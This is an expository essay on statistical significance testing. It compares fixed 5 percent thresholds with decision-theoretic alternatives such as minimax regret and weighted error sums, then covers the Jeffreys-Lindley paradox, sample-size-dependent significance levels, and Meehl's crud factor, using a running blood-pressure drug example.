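No single significance level gives the company the right decision in all three rows, although Lakens is right that each row has a critical value and a corresponding p-value. With a poor experiment, the company should buy on evidence too weak for most journals. It should turn down an innovation after an excellent experiment if the estimated benefit is $9,000, which is 9 standard errors above zero but less than the price.

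The company's significance level is nearly constant if it tests whether the benefit exceeds the $10,000 price, as a defender of testing could propose, instead of whether it exceeds zero. But that level is 48 to 50 percent, far above 5 percent, because the cutoff is only 0.05 standard errors above the price in the first row and even closer in the others.

Gelman found a loss function that produces a fixed threshold against zero. Suppose the company cares only about being right on whether the benefit is positive, and loses L₁ if it wrongly adopts the innovation and L₂ if it wrongly rejects it. It should adopt when the probability of a positive benefit exceeds L₁/(L₁ + L₂). With a flat prior, this is a cutoff on the z-value that does not depend on s, and the one-sided 5 percent level is correct if L₁ is 19 times L₂. Gelman called this utility function "weird" because it counts a gain of a billion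 dollars as no better than a gain of 50 cents. That criticism is fair for a business but weaker for a physiologist who wants to know whether a hormone raises or lowers blood pressure. Gelman said he was less sure what decision analysis could add in science, since he saw no need to accept or reject scientific hypotheses.

### Choosing the treatment that did better

The economist Charles Manski has argued for two decades that clinical researchers should replace hypothesis tests with Wald's decision theory, including in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data: Statistical Decision Theory Should Supplant Hypothesis Testing* (2019). He gives three objections to testing in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). Testing allows a much higher probability of missing a better treatment than of adopting a worse one, without giving doctors a reason to accept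 that. It counts errors but ignores how much each one harms patients. It is also designed to compare two treatments, but doctors often have several to choose from.

His example of the harm is an early trial of the antiviral drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who had standard care alone. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 more. Because the interval included zero, the researchers concluded that "no benefit was observed". Manski replies that the results were suggestive evidence of a benefit. He adds that standard care for a new disease had not earned the deference that a significance test gives it. (The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. That does not settle which conclusion was reasonable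 on the early data, but it shows how little a trial of 199 patients could establish.)

Manski recommends judging a decision rule by its regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the welfare that patients lose from that choice. Regret depends on the true effects, which nobody knows, so he looks for the rule with the smallest maximum regret. In common settings, that rule is the same or nearly the same as what he calls the empirical success rule, which chooses the treatment with the better average result in the trial.

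Suppose the blood-pressure drug is free and has no side effects, and that patients' welfare equals the fall in blood pressure. In a trial of 100 patients, the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.17 mmHg. This occurs when the true effect is 0.75 mmHg in either direction, and the rule picks the wrong option 23 percent of the time. A one-sided 5 percent test has a maximum regret of 0.84 mmHg, which occurs when the drug lowers blood pressure by about 1.45 mmHg and the test fails to detect the effect 58 percent of the time.

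The empirical success rule is itself a fixed threshold, with a z-value cutoff of zero at every sample size, which is a one-sided significance level of 50 percent. Such a lenient level is a problem only if prescribing a useless drug does harm, and a free drug with no effects, good or bad, does none. False positives for such a drug, which a significance test guards against, therefore produce no regret. If the drug has a price or side effects, the welfare function should include them, and they then work like the $10,000 in Gelman's example.

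Regret can also justify a one-sided 5 percent test, for someone who thinks a given amount of harm from a bad drug is about 100 times as bad as the same amount of benefit lost. Under this test, the maximum regret from prescribing a harmful drug is 0.008 mmHg, about a hundredth of the maximum regret from withholding a good one, so that weighting makes the two about equal. The ratio is the same for every sample size because both regrets shrink in proportion to the standard error. Doctors often put more weight on harm they cause, but a factor of 100 would need a good argument.

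In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that people can act without accepting any hypothesis. He says that neither philosophers nor statisticians who study testing have recognised this, although Jeffrey made the same point against Rudner. Manski's own contribution is a practical way to choose when nobody can supply the probability that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report.

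### Using utility to choose the sample size

A utility function can also be used to choose the sample size directly. Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, reconsidered MSLT-II, a melanoma trial that compared surgery to remove lymph nodes with ultrasound monitoring. The investigators enrolled 1,939 patients, having calculated that 1,925 would give 83 percent power to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in three-year survival.

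Manski and Tetenov scored survival as 1 and death as 0, and subtracted 0.2 if surgery left a patient with lymphedema, a chronic swelling. The investigators had accepted a 17 percent chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference, so Manski and Tetenov treated a regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085, as tolerable. They found that 244 patients in each group would limit the maximum regret to that level.

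A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. The maximum regret of the empirical success rule is about 0.17 standard errors of the difference in average welfare. In the worst case, the variances of individual welfare under the two treatments sum to about 0.6, so with n patients in each group the standard error is √(0.6/n). Setting 0.17 × √(0.6/n) equal to 0.0085 gives n ≈ 240.

The smaller sample of 488 patients depends on two assumptions that the investigators might have rejected. The first is that a 17 percent risk is acceptable for both kinds of error, as Manski and Tetenov assume. The investigators accepted that risk only for misses and held false positives to 5 percent. The second is that doctors will choose the treatment with the better average outcome, even if the difference is not significant. With 488 patients, the power of a 5 percent test to detect the same survival difference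 would fall from 83 to about 31 percent, so a journal or guideline panel that still required significance would probably call the trial inconclusive. Manski and Tetenov limit their proposal to trials of treatments already in use, because trials for drug approval involve legal constraints and companies' incentives.

A regret of 0.0085 equals 8.5 deaths per thousand patients. Whether reducing this regret is worth recruiting more people depends on how many future patients will benefit. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) showed that the trial size that maximises expected utility grows with the square root of the whole patient population, once that population is large.

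In their simplest example, the standard treatment works half the time, and the success rate of a new treatment could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Everyone in the trial gets the new treatment, and afterwards everyone else gets whichever looks better. A patient in the trial has an average success rate of 50 percent. If doctors knew which treatment was better, the average would be 62.5 percent, so each trial patient gives up 0.125 successes. After a trial of n patients, doctors will sometimes choose wrongly, which costs each later patient about 0.125/n successes. For a population of N, the total loss is roughly

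0.125n + 0.125N/n

This is smallest when n equals √N. For a disease with 100 patients, the formula gives a trial of 10, and an exact calculation gives 9. For a million patients, the formula gives 1,000. Stallard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have very rarely used this approach.

Trial planners can also fix the significance level and use a utility function to choose the sample size. *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* describes the significance level as a preset quality criterion but regards the usual 80 or 90 percent power as much more arbitrary, and suggests deriving power from expected utility. Suppose a company thinks its drug is equally likely to lower blood pressure by 2 mmHg or not at all. Approval requires significance at a one-sided 2.5 percent level, and each trial patient costs £10,000. If an effective approved drug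 is worth £20 million to the company, its best trial has about 270 patients and 91 percent power. If the drug is worth £100 million, the best trial has about 420 patients and 98 percent power. The chance of approving a useless drug is 2.5 percent in either case, so it does not affect the company's choice of sample size, and the regulator cannot use the company's utility function to judge whether 2.5 percent is the right level.

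### Whether expected utility should replace testing

*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), a reply to Manski, argues that expected utility theory is not necessarily better than significance testing and "need not supplant" it. It argues that scientists should choose between the two according to their circumstances.

One of the paper's reasons is that expected utility theory has well-documented weaknesses, for which it cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their 1979 work showed that people often do not choose as the theory predicts. That is a problem for using the theory to describe behaviour, but it does not show that a doctor should ignore how much harm each error would do. The paper also describes Manski's approach as Bayesian, but minimising the maximum regret requires no prior probabilities.

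The paper is more persuasive when it combines the two approaches. In its example, a factory tests devices for faults, and the paper finds the significance level that minimises the expected cost of rejecting good devices and passing bad ones. For the two cost ratios it illustrates, the best cutoff is below 1.5 standard errors, so the significance level is above about 7 percent. This is still a significance test, but its level comes from the factory's costs, as Manski would want. Gelman still recommends abandoning significance thresholds, but he grants that there can be good reasons to keep them, since other researchers understand them and a full Bayesian decision analysis has "lots of knobs" that a careless or dishonest researcher can turn.

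The strongest part of the 2026 reply concerns cases where nobody can state how harmful each error is. The reply argues that in drug trials it seems reasonable to minimise the false-positive rate instead of assigning a loss to each error. Taken literally, that would mean approving nothing, since a regulator that rejects every drug has no false positives. Any policy that approves some drugs has to give some weight to the patients who would otherwise miss an effective drug.

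Its other example, whether the world is warming, is harder for Manski to handle. A false conclusion would harm a farmer, an insurer and a government differently, so the scientists analysing temperature records have no single welfare function to maximise. Like Jeffrey's scientist, who had to advise both a physician and a vet, they could not suit all their readers with a fixed 5 percent level either.

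## Whether a threshold that falls with sample size can do without a utility function

Scientists who cannot agree on a welfare function might still agree on a formula that sets a stricter significance level for larger samples. A field could publish that formula and stop using 5 percent for every study. Much of the support for this compromise comes from a conflict between p-values and Bayes factors that Jeffreys found in the 1930s.

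### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Suppose that blood-pressure trials of several sizes all give a z-value of exactly 1.96, so each is just significant at the 5 percent level. To calculate a Bayes factor, the researcher has to say what effects the drug might have if it has any. Let that prior distribution be normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ, or 10 mmHg. The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis is then

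√(1 + n) × e^(−(z²/2) × n/(1 + n))

| Sample size | Average fall observed | Bayes factor in favour of no effect | Probability of no effect, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 mmHg | 0.58 | 37 percent |
| 100 | 1.96 mmHg | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.196 mmHg | 15 | 94 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0196 mmHg | 147 | 99.3 percent |

The p-value is 0.05 in every row, but the result is weak evidence against the null hypothesis with 10 patients and strong evidence for it with a million.

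The reason is the √n in the formula. If the drug does nothing, the sample mean should fall within a few standard errors of zero, and that range narrows as the sample grows. The probability density of a result at a fixed z-value therefore rises with √n under the null. The alternative spreads its probability over effects of many millimetres, however many patients there are. A fall of 0.02 mmHg is a little surprising if the drug does nothing, but far more surprising if its effect is drawn from that wide range.

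Dennis Lindley, the British statistician who made the conflict famous, wrote in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) that a 5 percent result "in to-day's small sample does not mean the same" as one in tomorrow's large sample. He added that Neyman and Pearson's theory "does not justify the practice of keeping the significance level fixed". He recalled that Pearson had worked out, in a 1953 discussion, how a researcher with constant losses and prior probabilities should vary the significance level with sample size.

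Jeffreys had objected to fixed thresholds two decades earlier. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) quotes a 1934 letter in which he complained to Fisher that researchers kept a term in an equation if it exceeded "some arbitrary multiple of its standard error". The tests he published from 1935 onwards also depend on √n. He expected them to contradict p-values only very rarely. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, thinks he was too optimistic. With the prior used above and 16,816 observations, a result that is just significant at 5 percent leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of 95 percent, and many databases of health records are far larger.

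### How much the paradox owes to the prior

Mayo's objection to putting a lump of prior probability on zero applies here too. In *Souvenir From the NISS Stat Debate for Users of Bayes Factors* (2020), she attributes most of the supposed evidence for the null to this "spiked concentration of prior belief" and argues that anyone without grounds for such a belief should not use a default Bayes factor.

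The width of the prior matters too. If its standard deviation is *w* times σ, the formula still holds with nw² in place of *n*, so making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as recruiting a hundred times as many patients. A researcher could produce a Bayes factor of 15 in favour of the null from only 100 patients by allowing for effects of around 100 mmHg, even though no drug has an effect that large. Lovric calls this problem Bartlett's anomaly, after the statistician who pointed it out in 1957, and distinguishes it from the paradox, in which the prior stays fixed and the sample grows.

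A prior with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg would suit a blood-pressure drug better than one of 10 mmHg. At a z-value of 1.96, the narrower prior gives Bayes factors in favour of the null of 0.48 with 100 patients, 2.9 with 10,000 and 29 with a million. The paradox appears at a larger sample size, but the Bayes factor still grows with √n in large samples.

In *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?* (2013), Spanos agrees that it is a fallacy to treat a rejection as equally good evidence for a particular alternative at every sample size. But he argues that Bayesians are open to the opposite fallacy of treating data as evidence for the null when the data also fit other values. The trial of a million patients supports his argument. Its result favours zero over the whole spread of alternatives by 147 to 1, yet it favours a true fall of 0.02 mmHg over zero by nearly 7 to 1. And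 if the drug has some effect, the odds are 39 to 1 that it lowers blood pressure rather than raises it. So the Bayes factor of 147 is a reason to prefer "no effect" to "an effect that could easily be 10 mmHg", but not a reason to think that the effect is zero to the second decimal place.

This limits what the paradox proves, but it doesn't justify the fixed level. Lindley gave an example where a lump of probability on one value is plainly right, because two genes on different chromosomes have a linkage parameter of exactly one half. Wagenmakers and Ly also show that the conflict doesn't need an exact null. Suppose the sceptic's hypothesis is that the drug has some tiny effect, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 mmHg. A just-significant result from a million patients still favours the sceptic by about 98 to 1 over the 10 mmHg prior. The only difference is that this factor cannot exceed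 100, the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Wagenmakers and Ly also point out that two frequentists can disagree in the same way. One fixes the false-positive rate at 5 percent and minimises the false-negative rate, while the other minimises a weighted sum of the two rates. In a large enough sample they will reach opposite verdicts on the same data, though neither has assumed anything about how probable the null hypothesis is.

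### Minimising a weighted sum of errors

Pericchi and Pereira (2013), in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, turn the second frequentist's method into a practical rule. In their example, the observations have a standard deviation of 3, the null hypothesis is a mean of −1 and the alternative is a mean of 1. A statistician designs a study with a 5 percent false-positive rate and a miss rate of about 10 percent, which takes 20 observations. The researchers then collect 100, because the extra 80 cost them nothing.

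At the 5 percent level, the miss rate is now about 3 in 10 million. A sample mean of −0.5 leads to the conclusion that the true mean is 1, although −0.5 is much closer to −1. Pericchi and Pereira ask why more information should be bad.

The proposed remedy is to find the weights that would have justified the original design and keep them. The design implies a weighted cost ratio *k* of about 1.6. With the same *k*, the best level falls from 5 percent at the planned sample size to 0.033 percent at the actual 100 observations. The rule also raises the level when the sample is smaller than planned. If dropouts left only 10 observations, the 5 percent level would mean a miss rate of 32 percent, whereas the same weights give a level of about 10 percent and a miss rate of about 20 percent.

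Pericchi and Pereira answer the worry about choosing weights by saying that the choice "has been already done". That is true if the designer thought about the two errors, but the 5 percent in the original design was the usual convention, and a designer who settled for 80 percent power would have got a *k* of 2.7. If Royall was right that planners arrive at 80 percent because they cannot afford more patients, the weights reflect a budget constraint, and the rule keeps using them for samples where that constraint no longer applies.

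The blood-pressure trial shows how much the weights matter. For the one-sided test of no effect against a fall of 2 mmHg, the best cutoff is *d*/2 + (ln *k*)/*d* standard errors, where *d* is the size of that fall in standard errors.

| Sample size | Best z-value cutoff, k = 1 | Significance level, k = 1 | Cutoff in mmHg, k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 16 percent | −0.15 | 1.00 | 2.15 |
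| 400 | 2 | 2.3 percent | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.003 percent | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

With equal weights, the rule is to conclude that the drug works if the average fall is more than 1 mmHg, which is halfway between the two hypotheses. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks, so 1 mmHg equals more standard errors and the significance level drops.

With 100 patients, the cutoff depends mostly on the weights. Someone with a *k* of 0.1 would accept the drug even if blood pressure had risen slightly, and someone with a *k* of 10 would want a fall of more than 2 mmHg. With 1,600 patients, their cutoffs differ by only 0.14 mmHg, and the choice of 2 mmHg as the alternative matters more. If the researcher had chosen 1 mmHg, the cutoff for equal weights would be 0.5 mmHg in every row.

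Psychologists have taken up this approach. In 2018 Lakens and more than eighty co-authors answered the proposal for a 0.005 level with an article called *Justify your alpha*. They rejected any single default and asked researchers to choose a level when designing each study and explain the choice. The article left open how to choose the level, but Maximilian Maier and Lakens later gave a method in a primer of nearly the same name. Researchers state how much worse one error is than the other and how probable each hypothesis is, then choose the level that either minimises the weighted sum of the two error rates or balances the weighted rates.

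Balancing is Lehmann's fixed ratio with the miss rate set to *k* times the false-positive rate, where *k* is how many times worse a false positive is than a miss. In the blood-pressure trial, with 400 patients and a *k* of 4, minimising gives a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent and a miss rate of 4.9 percent, while balancing gives 1.1 and 4.4 percent. The expected loss is less than 1 percent higher with balancing. Either way, the researcher has to supply *k* and an effect size. This amounts to a small utility function that treats all false positives as equally bad and gives all misses the same, lower weight.

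### Formulas tied to the sample size

Other rules require the researcher to supply only the sample size. Mayo recalls in *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016) that the British statistician I. J. Good recommended lowering the required p-value as *n* increases. In 1982 Good proposed that researchers report a standardised p-value, which is the ordinary p-value multiplied by √(n/100) or one half, whichever is smaller. This converts every result to its rough equivalent in a sample of 100. For example, a p-value of 0.01 from 10,000 patients becomes 0.1.

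Good's √n is the same √n that appears in the Bayes factor. When the sample is large and the prior has a standard deviation of σ, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is about √n × e^(−z²/2). To keep the Bayes factor at the cutoff constant as the sample grows from n₀ to *n*, the squared cutoff for z has to rise by ln(n/n₀). María-Eglée Pérez and Luis Pericchi based their 2014 "adaptive alpha" on a similar calculation. The researcher picks a sample size at which a 5 percent significance level is acceptable, and the formula gives the level for every other size.

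All the rules in the next table start at 5 percent for 100 patients. The last column shows the weighted-sum rule for testing no effect against an effect of 2 mmHg, with *k* set to 3.6 so that the one-sided 5 percent level is optimal for 100 patients.

| Sample size | Good's rule | Constant Bayes factor | Weighted sum, zero against 2 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 percent | 12 percent | 3.7 percent |
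| 100 | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.6 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percent | 0.37 percent | 4 × 10⁻²² percent |

Good's rule and the constant Bayes factor give nearly the same significance levels. The weighted-sum rule gives a stricter level than either at 25 patients, and at 10,000 its level is stricter by twenty orders of magnitude. Deciding that the level should fall with sample size is therefore not enough to set it, because reasonable ways of lowering it give very different levels.

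Good's rule and the weighted-sum rule also treat small effects differently. In a trial of a million patients, Good's rule counts an average fall of 0.035 mmHg as significant. That is nearly twice the fall required at the 5 percent level, but no patient would notice it. The weighted-sum rule requires a fall of about 1 mmHg. Good's rule guards against mistaking a zero effect for a real one, but someone who cares about the size of the effect needs a different safeguard.

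Another proposal comes closer to doing without utilities. Maier and Lakens suggest that researchers who cannot say how serious each kind of error would be should at least lower the significance level far enough that a significant result is never evidence for the null hypothesis. This requirement concerns only evidence, and it is hard to object to. With 10,000 patients and the prior of 10 mmHg, it rules out any two-sided level above 0.24 percent.

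With the prior of 2 mmHg, however, the limit is 1.4 percent, so someone still has to decide what effects are plausible. The requirement also rules out bad levels without determining which of the remaining levels is best. A researcher who sets the level exactly at the limit rejects the null whenever the data favour the alternative at all, which is the best policy only if *k* is 1.

Wagenmakers and Ly doubt that Jeffreys would have supported the proposal to replace 0.05 with 0.005. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, a summary of their paper, they note that the stricter level is still a constant multiple of the standard error. It matches Good's rule only at a sample size of 10,000.

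### How fast the level should fall

Two papers from February 2026 use decision theory to find how fast the threshold should fall as the sample grows. In *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026) consider a point null against a smooth prior and find the cutoff that minimises expected loss when each kind of error carries a fixed loss. The square of this cutoff is ln n plus a constant, where n is the sample size. With equal weights and a Cauchy prior, which allows for more large effects than a normal one, the best z-value cutoff is 2.25 for a sample of 100 (a significance level of 2.4 percent) and 3.46 for a sample of 100,000 (0.05 percent). Below about 30 observations, the best cutoff is lower than 1.96.

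The ln n comes from balancing two risks, false positives and misses. Raising the cutoff z lowers the false-positive rate roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2). In a large sample, the effects still missed are mostly within a few standard errors of zero, and the prior probability of such an effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The two risks stay in balance if e^(−z²/2) shrinks at the same rate, which happens when z² grows like ln n. With a constant cutoff, misses disappear as n grows but the false-positive rate stays the same, so the expected loss never falls below a certain level.

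Datta and colleagues stress that the growth rate is the same for all smooth priors and that unequal losses only change the constant. This sounds like good news for anyone who wants a formula without utilities, but the constant is large. For the normal prior with a standard deviation of σ, the squared cutoff is

z² = ln n + 2 ln k = ln(nk²)

A *k* of 10 therefore raises the cutoff exactly as much as a hundredfold increase in the sample. Increasing the sample from 100 patients to a million raises the best cutoff from 2.1 to 3.7, and so does keeping 100 patients but giving false positives a weight of 100. A researcher who adjusts for sample size but ignores this weight may be leaving out the larger influence on the cutoff.

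Even the cutoff's growth rate depends on how the loss from a miss varies with the size of the effect. The calculation above treats missing a fall of 0.01 mmHg as being just as bad as missing one of 10 mmHg. Datta and colleagues recount a 1965 result by Rubin and Sethuraman that if the loss is proportional to the effect, the squared cutoff grows like 2 ln n, and if it is proportional to the square of the effect, like 3 ln n. Missing a small effect then does little harm, so the researcher can be stricter. Apart from slowly changing factors, a hundredfold increase in the sample should make the significance level 10 times stricter if all misses are equally bad, 100 times stricter under the proportional loss and 1,000 times stricter under the squared one. Good's √n is the right rate only for the first of these three losses.

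*Bayes Risk for Goodness of Fit Tests* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) extends the argument to tests of whether data follow an assumed distribution. It shows that the best significance level falls as a power of *n*, with an exponent that depends on how much prior probability lies close to the null. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and the assumed one, it puts this level at about 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 observations.

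They allow one exception, which they call "degenerate": a constant level can be the best choice if the prior puts no probability close to the null. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the best level falls even faster, at an exponential rate, if every alternative is well away from the null. The weighted-sum column in the table above shows this exponential fall. Their formula suggests instead that the level stays constant if the probability of an effect within, say, two standard errors of zero does not shrink with the standard error.

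A constant significance level can be reasonable if the effects researchers expect get smaller as their samples get larger. Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, and finds that the Bayes factor then doesn't depend on *n*. The same is true of a prior whose width is a fixed multiple of the standard error. Wagenmakers and Ly would object that a drug doesn't get weaker because more people take part in the trial, but researchers who expect a weak drug do recruit more people. If everyone in a field recruits just enough patients to detect the effect they expect, sample size is a clue to the likely effect, and a constant level is a reasonable choice. It isn't reasonable in a field where researchers analyse whatever records they happen to have.

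Polson and colleagues limit their conclusions to people who want to minimise this kind of expected loss. Rice's researcher, who wants to state the direction of an effect and gives no special weight to zero, can still use the same threshold at every sample size.

### How costly the wrong weights are

A defender of sample-size formulas can accept all this and reply, correctly for large samples, that a roughly right formula is much better than a fixed level. Suppose the true *k* for the blood-pressure drug is 10, but the field has adopted a formula based on a *k* of 1. The table gives the expected loss on a scale where never approving the drug has a loss of 1.

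| Sample size | One-sided 5 percent level | Formula with k = 1 | Best rule, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.75 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

With 1,600 patients, the formula removes nearly all of the avoidable loss even though its weights are wrong by a factor of ten. With 100 patients, it does worse than the convention it was meant to replace, and worse than ignoring the trial. The usual argument for sliding levels focuses on large samples, where errors in the weights cause little loss. Most clinical trials and psychology experiments are small enough for the weights to matter.

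The table also assumes that the drug either does nothing or lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg. If the true fall is 0.5 mmHg, a trial of 1,600 patients will miss it 98 percent of the time under the formula with a *k* of 1, about 69 percent of the time under Good's rule and 48 percent of the time under the ordinary two-sided 5 percent level. Missing the effect is harmless if 0.5 mmHg is too little to justify a prescription, but it is a serious loss if the drug is cheap and safe and hundreds of millions of people might take it. A formula that contains only the sample size gives the same threshold in both cases.

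## Whether every effect becomes significant in a large enough sample

Suppose the blood-pressure drug really lowers the mean by 0.5 mmHg, or 0.05σ. Most trials of a few hundred patients will miss such a small effect, and nearly every trial of several thousand will detect it. Many critics of significance tests say that every null hypothesis fails in a large enough sample, so a significant result mainly shows how much data the researcher could collect. Their argument relies on the theorem that the p-value goes to zero as the sample grows, unless the true effect is exactly zero. It also relies on the empirical claim that effects of exactly zero hardly ever occur, which is much easier to dispute.

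### How fast the p-value shrinks

*Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (Shalizi, 2015) proves the theorem for a mean. Call the true mean μ. The sample mean equals μ plus a chance error, and dividing it by the standard error, σ/√n, gives the z-value:

z = √n × μ/σ + ε

Here ε is the chance error, measured in standard errors. It follows the same bell curve in all large samples, while the term before it grows with √n. The results for a true effect of 0.05σ are as follows.

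| Sample size | Typical z-value | p-value at that z-value | Power at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.32 | 17 percent |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.046 | 52 percent |
| 6,400 | 4 | 0.00006 | 98 percent |
| 25,600 | 8 | 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost 100 percent |

When z is large, the probability in the tails of the bell curve is e^(−z²/2) times a factor that changes much more slowly. Putting √n × μ/σ in place of z gives, apart from that factor,

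p ≈ e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

The p-value therefore shrinks exponentially, at a rate of μ²/2σ² per observation. For this drug the rate is 0.00125, so in large trials every additional 1,840 or so patients make the typical p-value ten times smaller. Individual trials vary a lot. With 6,400 patients, for example, z-values of 3 and 5 are both unsurprising, and their p-values are 0.003 and 0.0000006.

The p-value also depends on how much individual patients vary. Suppose a second drug lowers blood pressure by the same average of 0.5 mmHg, but its patients vary half as much. In a trial of 1,600 patients, its typical p-value is 0.00006, compared with 0.046 for the first drug.

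Shalizi extends the result beyond means. He calls a test consistent if its false-positive rate goes to zero and its power goes to one as the data accumulate. Such a test rejects when the p-value is below a cutoff that also goes to zero. If there is a real effect, the test almost always rejects eventually, so the p-value must almost always end up below the cutoff. A consistent test exists for nearly anything that researchers can estimate with increasing accuracy. A test at a fixed 5 percent level does not meet his definition, because its false-positive rate stays at 5 percent.

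The simple formula assumes that the observations are independent. Suppose instead that any two patients' results have a correlation of 0.01 because the same staff treat them all. With 10,000 patients, the true standard error of the average is then about ten times the usual estimate. A researcher who ignores this will find a useless drug significant in about 85 percent of trials. If the researcher allows for the correlation, extra patients from the same clinic soon add almost no information, so the p-value for a real effect need not go to zero.

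If the true effect is exactly zero and the observations are independent, only the random error ε is left. The p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5 percent of trials are significant at the 0.05 threshold, regardless of sample size.

A large enough sample can also be impossible to collect. *The Null Is Always False (Except When It Is True)* (Lakens, 2014) points out that a two-group study needs at least 31 million participants to have a decent chance of detecting a difference of 0.001 standard deviations. Even the simpler blood-pressure trial would need almost a thousand times the world's population for an effect of a millionth of a standard deviation. The theorem is true of such effects but has no practical consequences for them.

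### Early evidence that exact zeros are rare

Gwern's anthology *Everything Is Correlated* traces the claim in its title back more than a century. It includes an account of William Gosset, a self-taught statistician at a brewery, who found that in samples of thousands nearly everything was significant but much of it was unimportant. In a 1904 report for the brewery, he wrote that the odds a researcher should demand depend partly on "the importance of the issues at stake".

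Joseph Berkson made this claim explicitly in 1938, and *The Test of Significance in Psychological Research* (Bakan, 1966) quotes the passage at length. He was discussing the chi-squared test, which can check whether data follow a normal distribution by comparing the number of observations in each range with the number expected under that distribution. He asserted that with about 200,000 real observations the test would always reject the normal distribution, because no real quantity follows it exactly. Statisticians think a large sample is better than a small one, so if they already know what the large sample would show, Berkson argued, there seems to be no use in testing a smaller one, and the procedure "is no test at all".

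That conclusion is too strong, because someone who knows that a curve is slightly wrong can still learn from a small sample whether it is badly wrong. But Berkson's prediction about large samples held up well in psychology. Bakan ran a series of tests on data from about 60,000 people across the United States, and every test was significant, even when he divided people arbitrarily, such as into those east and west of the Mississippi, or those in Maine and those in the rest of the country.

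### Meehl's contrast between physics and psychology

The psychologist Paul Meehl explained in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) why this was a problem for scientific theories as well as for statistics. A physical theory usually predicts a number, and more precise data make the theory harder to support because they can expose smaller departures from that number. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and the researcher supports it by rejecting the hypothesis of no difference. If that hypothesis is nearly always false, more precise data make the theory easier to support.

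The two fields can use the same mathematics because a null hypothesis can be the theory itself, as it sometimes is in physics, rather than a claim of no effect.

Suppose a psychological theory has no truth in it and predicts the direction of a difference no better than a coin toss, and the real difference is 0.05σ. Suppose also that a physical theory predicts a value that is wrong by 0.05σ. The psychologist uses a one-sided test and the physicist a two-sided test, both at the 5 percent level. Their chances are as follows.

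| Sample size | Worthless directional theory gains support | False numerical theory survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 percent | 92 percent |
| 400 | 13 percent | 83 percent |
| 1,600 | 32 percent | 48 percent |
| 6,400 | 50 percent | 2 percent |

If the real difference were exactly zero, the psychological theory would gain support only 5 percent of the time, whatever the sample size. Researchers who think a significant result is hard to get by luck usually have that figure in mind.

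In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), Gelman admitted that he had read Meehl's paper many times without noticing this contrast. He illustrates the physicists' side with astronomy, where better data refuted circular orbits and led to elliptical ones. He thinks similarly exact theories in psychology would be gross oversimplifications. He recommends that psychologists keep improving imperfect models instead of rejecting null hypotheses that nobody believed.

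A commenter on the post objected that more data can also refute a directional prediction, if the real effect goes the other way. The objection is right, and it limits Meehl's argument. A theory passes a real test when it correctly predicts a surprising direction, but it gains very little from a significant result in the direction everyone expected, however small the p-value.

### The crud factor

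Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data to support the claim that exact zeros are rare. In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave a questionnaire to about 57,000 high school seniors, asking about their families, religion, hobbies and plans. In the 1967 paper, Meehl reported that 91 percent of the pairs among 45 variables had a significant association. He gave fuller results in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990). With the hobbies grouped into one variable and the school clubs into another, there were 15 variables, and all 105 pairs had a significant association. With 45 separate variables, 92 percent of the 990 pairs did, and more than 78 percent had p-values below one in a million.

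Some of the associations were odd. For example, 83 percent of Baptist children said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 percent of Lutherans. Meehl stressed that these were "facts about the world", not false positives. People's genes, upbringing and social class affect many traits at once, so almost any two traits share some causes. Two groups would have exactly the same average only if all these influences were equal or cancelled out. He called the resulting background of real but uninteresting correlations the "crud factor".

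Other researchers found the same pattern in smaller samples. In 1991, Standing, Sproule and Khouzam examined 135 variables for 2,058 people and found that a variable correlated significantly with an average of 41 percent of the others. In a 2007 paper excerpted in *Everything Is Correlated*, George Davey Smith and colleagues reported on 96 non-genetic characteristics of 4,286 British women.

| People | Variables | Smallest correlation significant at the 5 percent level (approximate) | Pairs significant |
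|---|---|---|---|
| 2,058 | 135 | 0.043 | 41 percent |
| 4,286 | 96 | 0.030 | 54 percent |
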